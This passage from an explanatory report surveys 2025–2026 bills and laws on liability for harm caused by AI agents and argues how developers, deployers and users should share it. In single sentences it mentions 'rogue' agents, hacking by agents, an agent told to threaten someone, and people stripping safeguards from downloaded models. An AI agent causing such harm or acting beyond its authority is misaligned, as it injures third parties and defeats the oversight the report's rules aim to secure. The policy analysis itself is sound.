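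*AI Identity* (2026) found no US federal law on AI identity and no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating work to AI agents.

### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, lawmakers had proposed many more liability rules than they had enacted. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in several states that would make companies pay for losses caused by misleading answers from their customer service chatbots, much as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada.

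Two strict liability bills would protect different people. New York's would cover injuries to people who were not using the AI (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025), while New Jersey's would make chatbot providers responsible for injuries to users (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026). The plumber's victim might therefore benefit from New York's bill but not from New Jersey's.

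Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developer of an AI system (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

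Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. But two weeks later, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That support leaves open which companies should pay.

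| Measure | Main rule | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software | Applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026 |
| New York A08833 | Strict developer liability to non-users | In committee, January 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Strict developer liability when nobody else is to blame | Held for further study, March 2026 |
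| New Jersey A5607 | Strict provider liability to chatbot users | In committee, November 2026 |
| Vermont H.792 | Reasonable care, with joint liability | Introduced in 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer liability, with deployers as a backup | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier third-party suits against developers | Draft, October 2026 |

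### Matching the rule to the kind of agent

A developer that runs its own closed model can usually see the logs, change the model and shut the agent down, and it often has more money than its customers. Strict developer liability suits this case well, with an exception for deliberate misuse by customers. After the Medicare breach, for example, the main need was a clear duty for OpenAI to compensate the Australian government and report promptly.

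Several companies may control parts of a heavily customized business tool. If the company that built the agent adds instructions and the deployer then switches off human approval, the model developer may have no practical way to prevent any resulting harm. Joint liability would let the victim collect compensation first, and the companies could then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. Courts should be careful about holding specialized agents to a higher standard, though. Kolt warns that this could persuade well-resourced developers to avoid making them, leaving the work to companies with less money for safety.

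The company that supplies a consumer agent should usually pay for the harm the agent causes. The company can test the agent and spread the cost among its users, few of whom could inspect the agent or pay a large judgment. If one user in 100,000 had an agent cause $1,000,000 of harm each year, insurance would cost about $10 per user a year before the insurer's expenses, half the price of a month's subscription to OpenAI's Dots. A user who told the agent to threaten someone should still be liable.

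A downloadable model may have no continuing supplier, which leaves whoever runs it as the only one who can supervise it. In that case, deployer liability and insurance make the most sense. The developer could remain liable for dangers it should have found before publishing the model, but not for harm caused by someone else removing its safeguards. A person who downloads a model to commit crimes will probably remove its ID and buy no insurance, so banks and email services might have to restrict agents they cannot identify.
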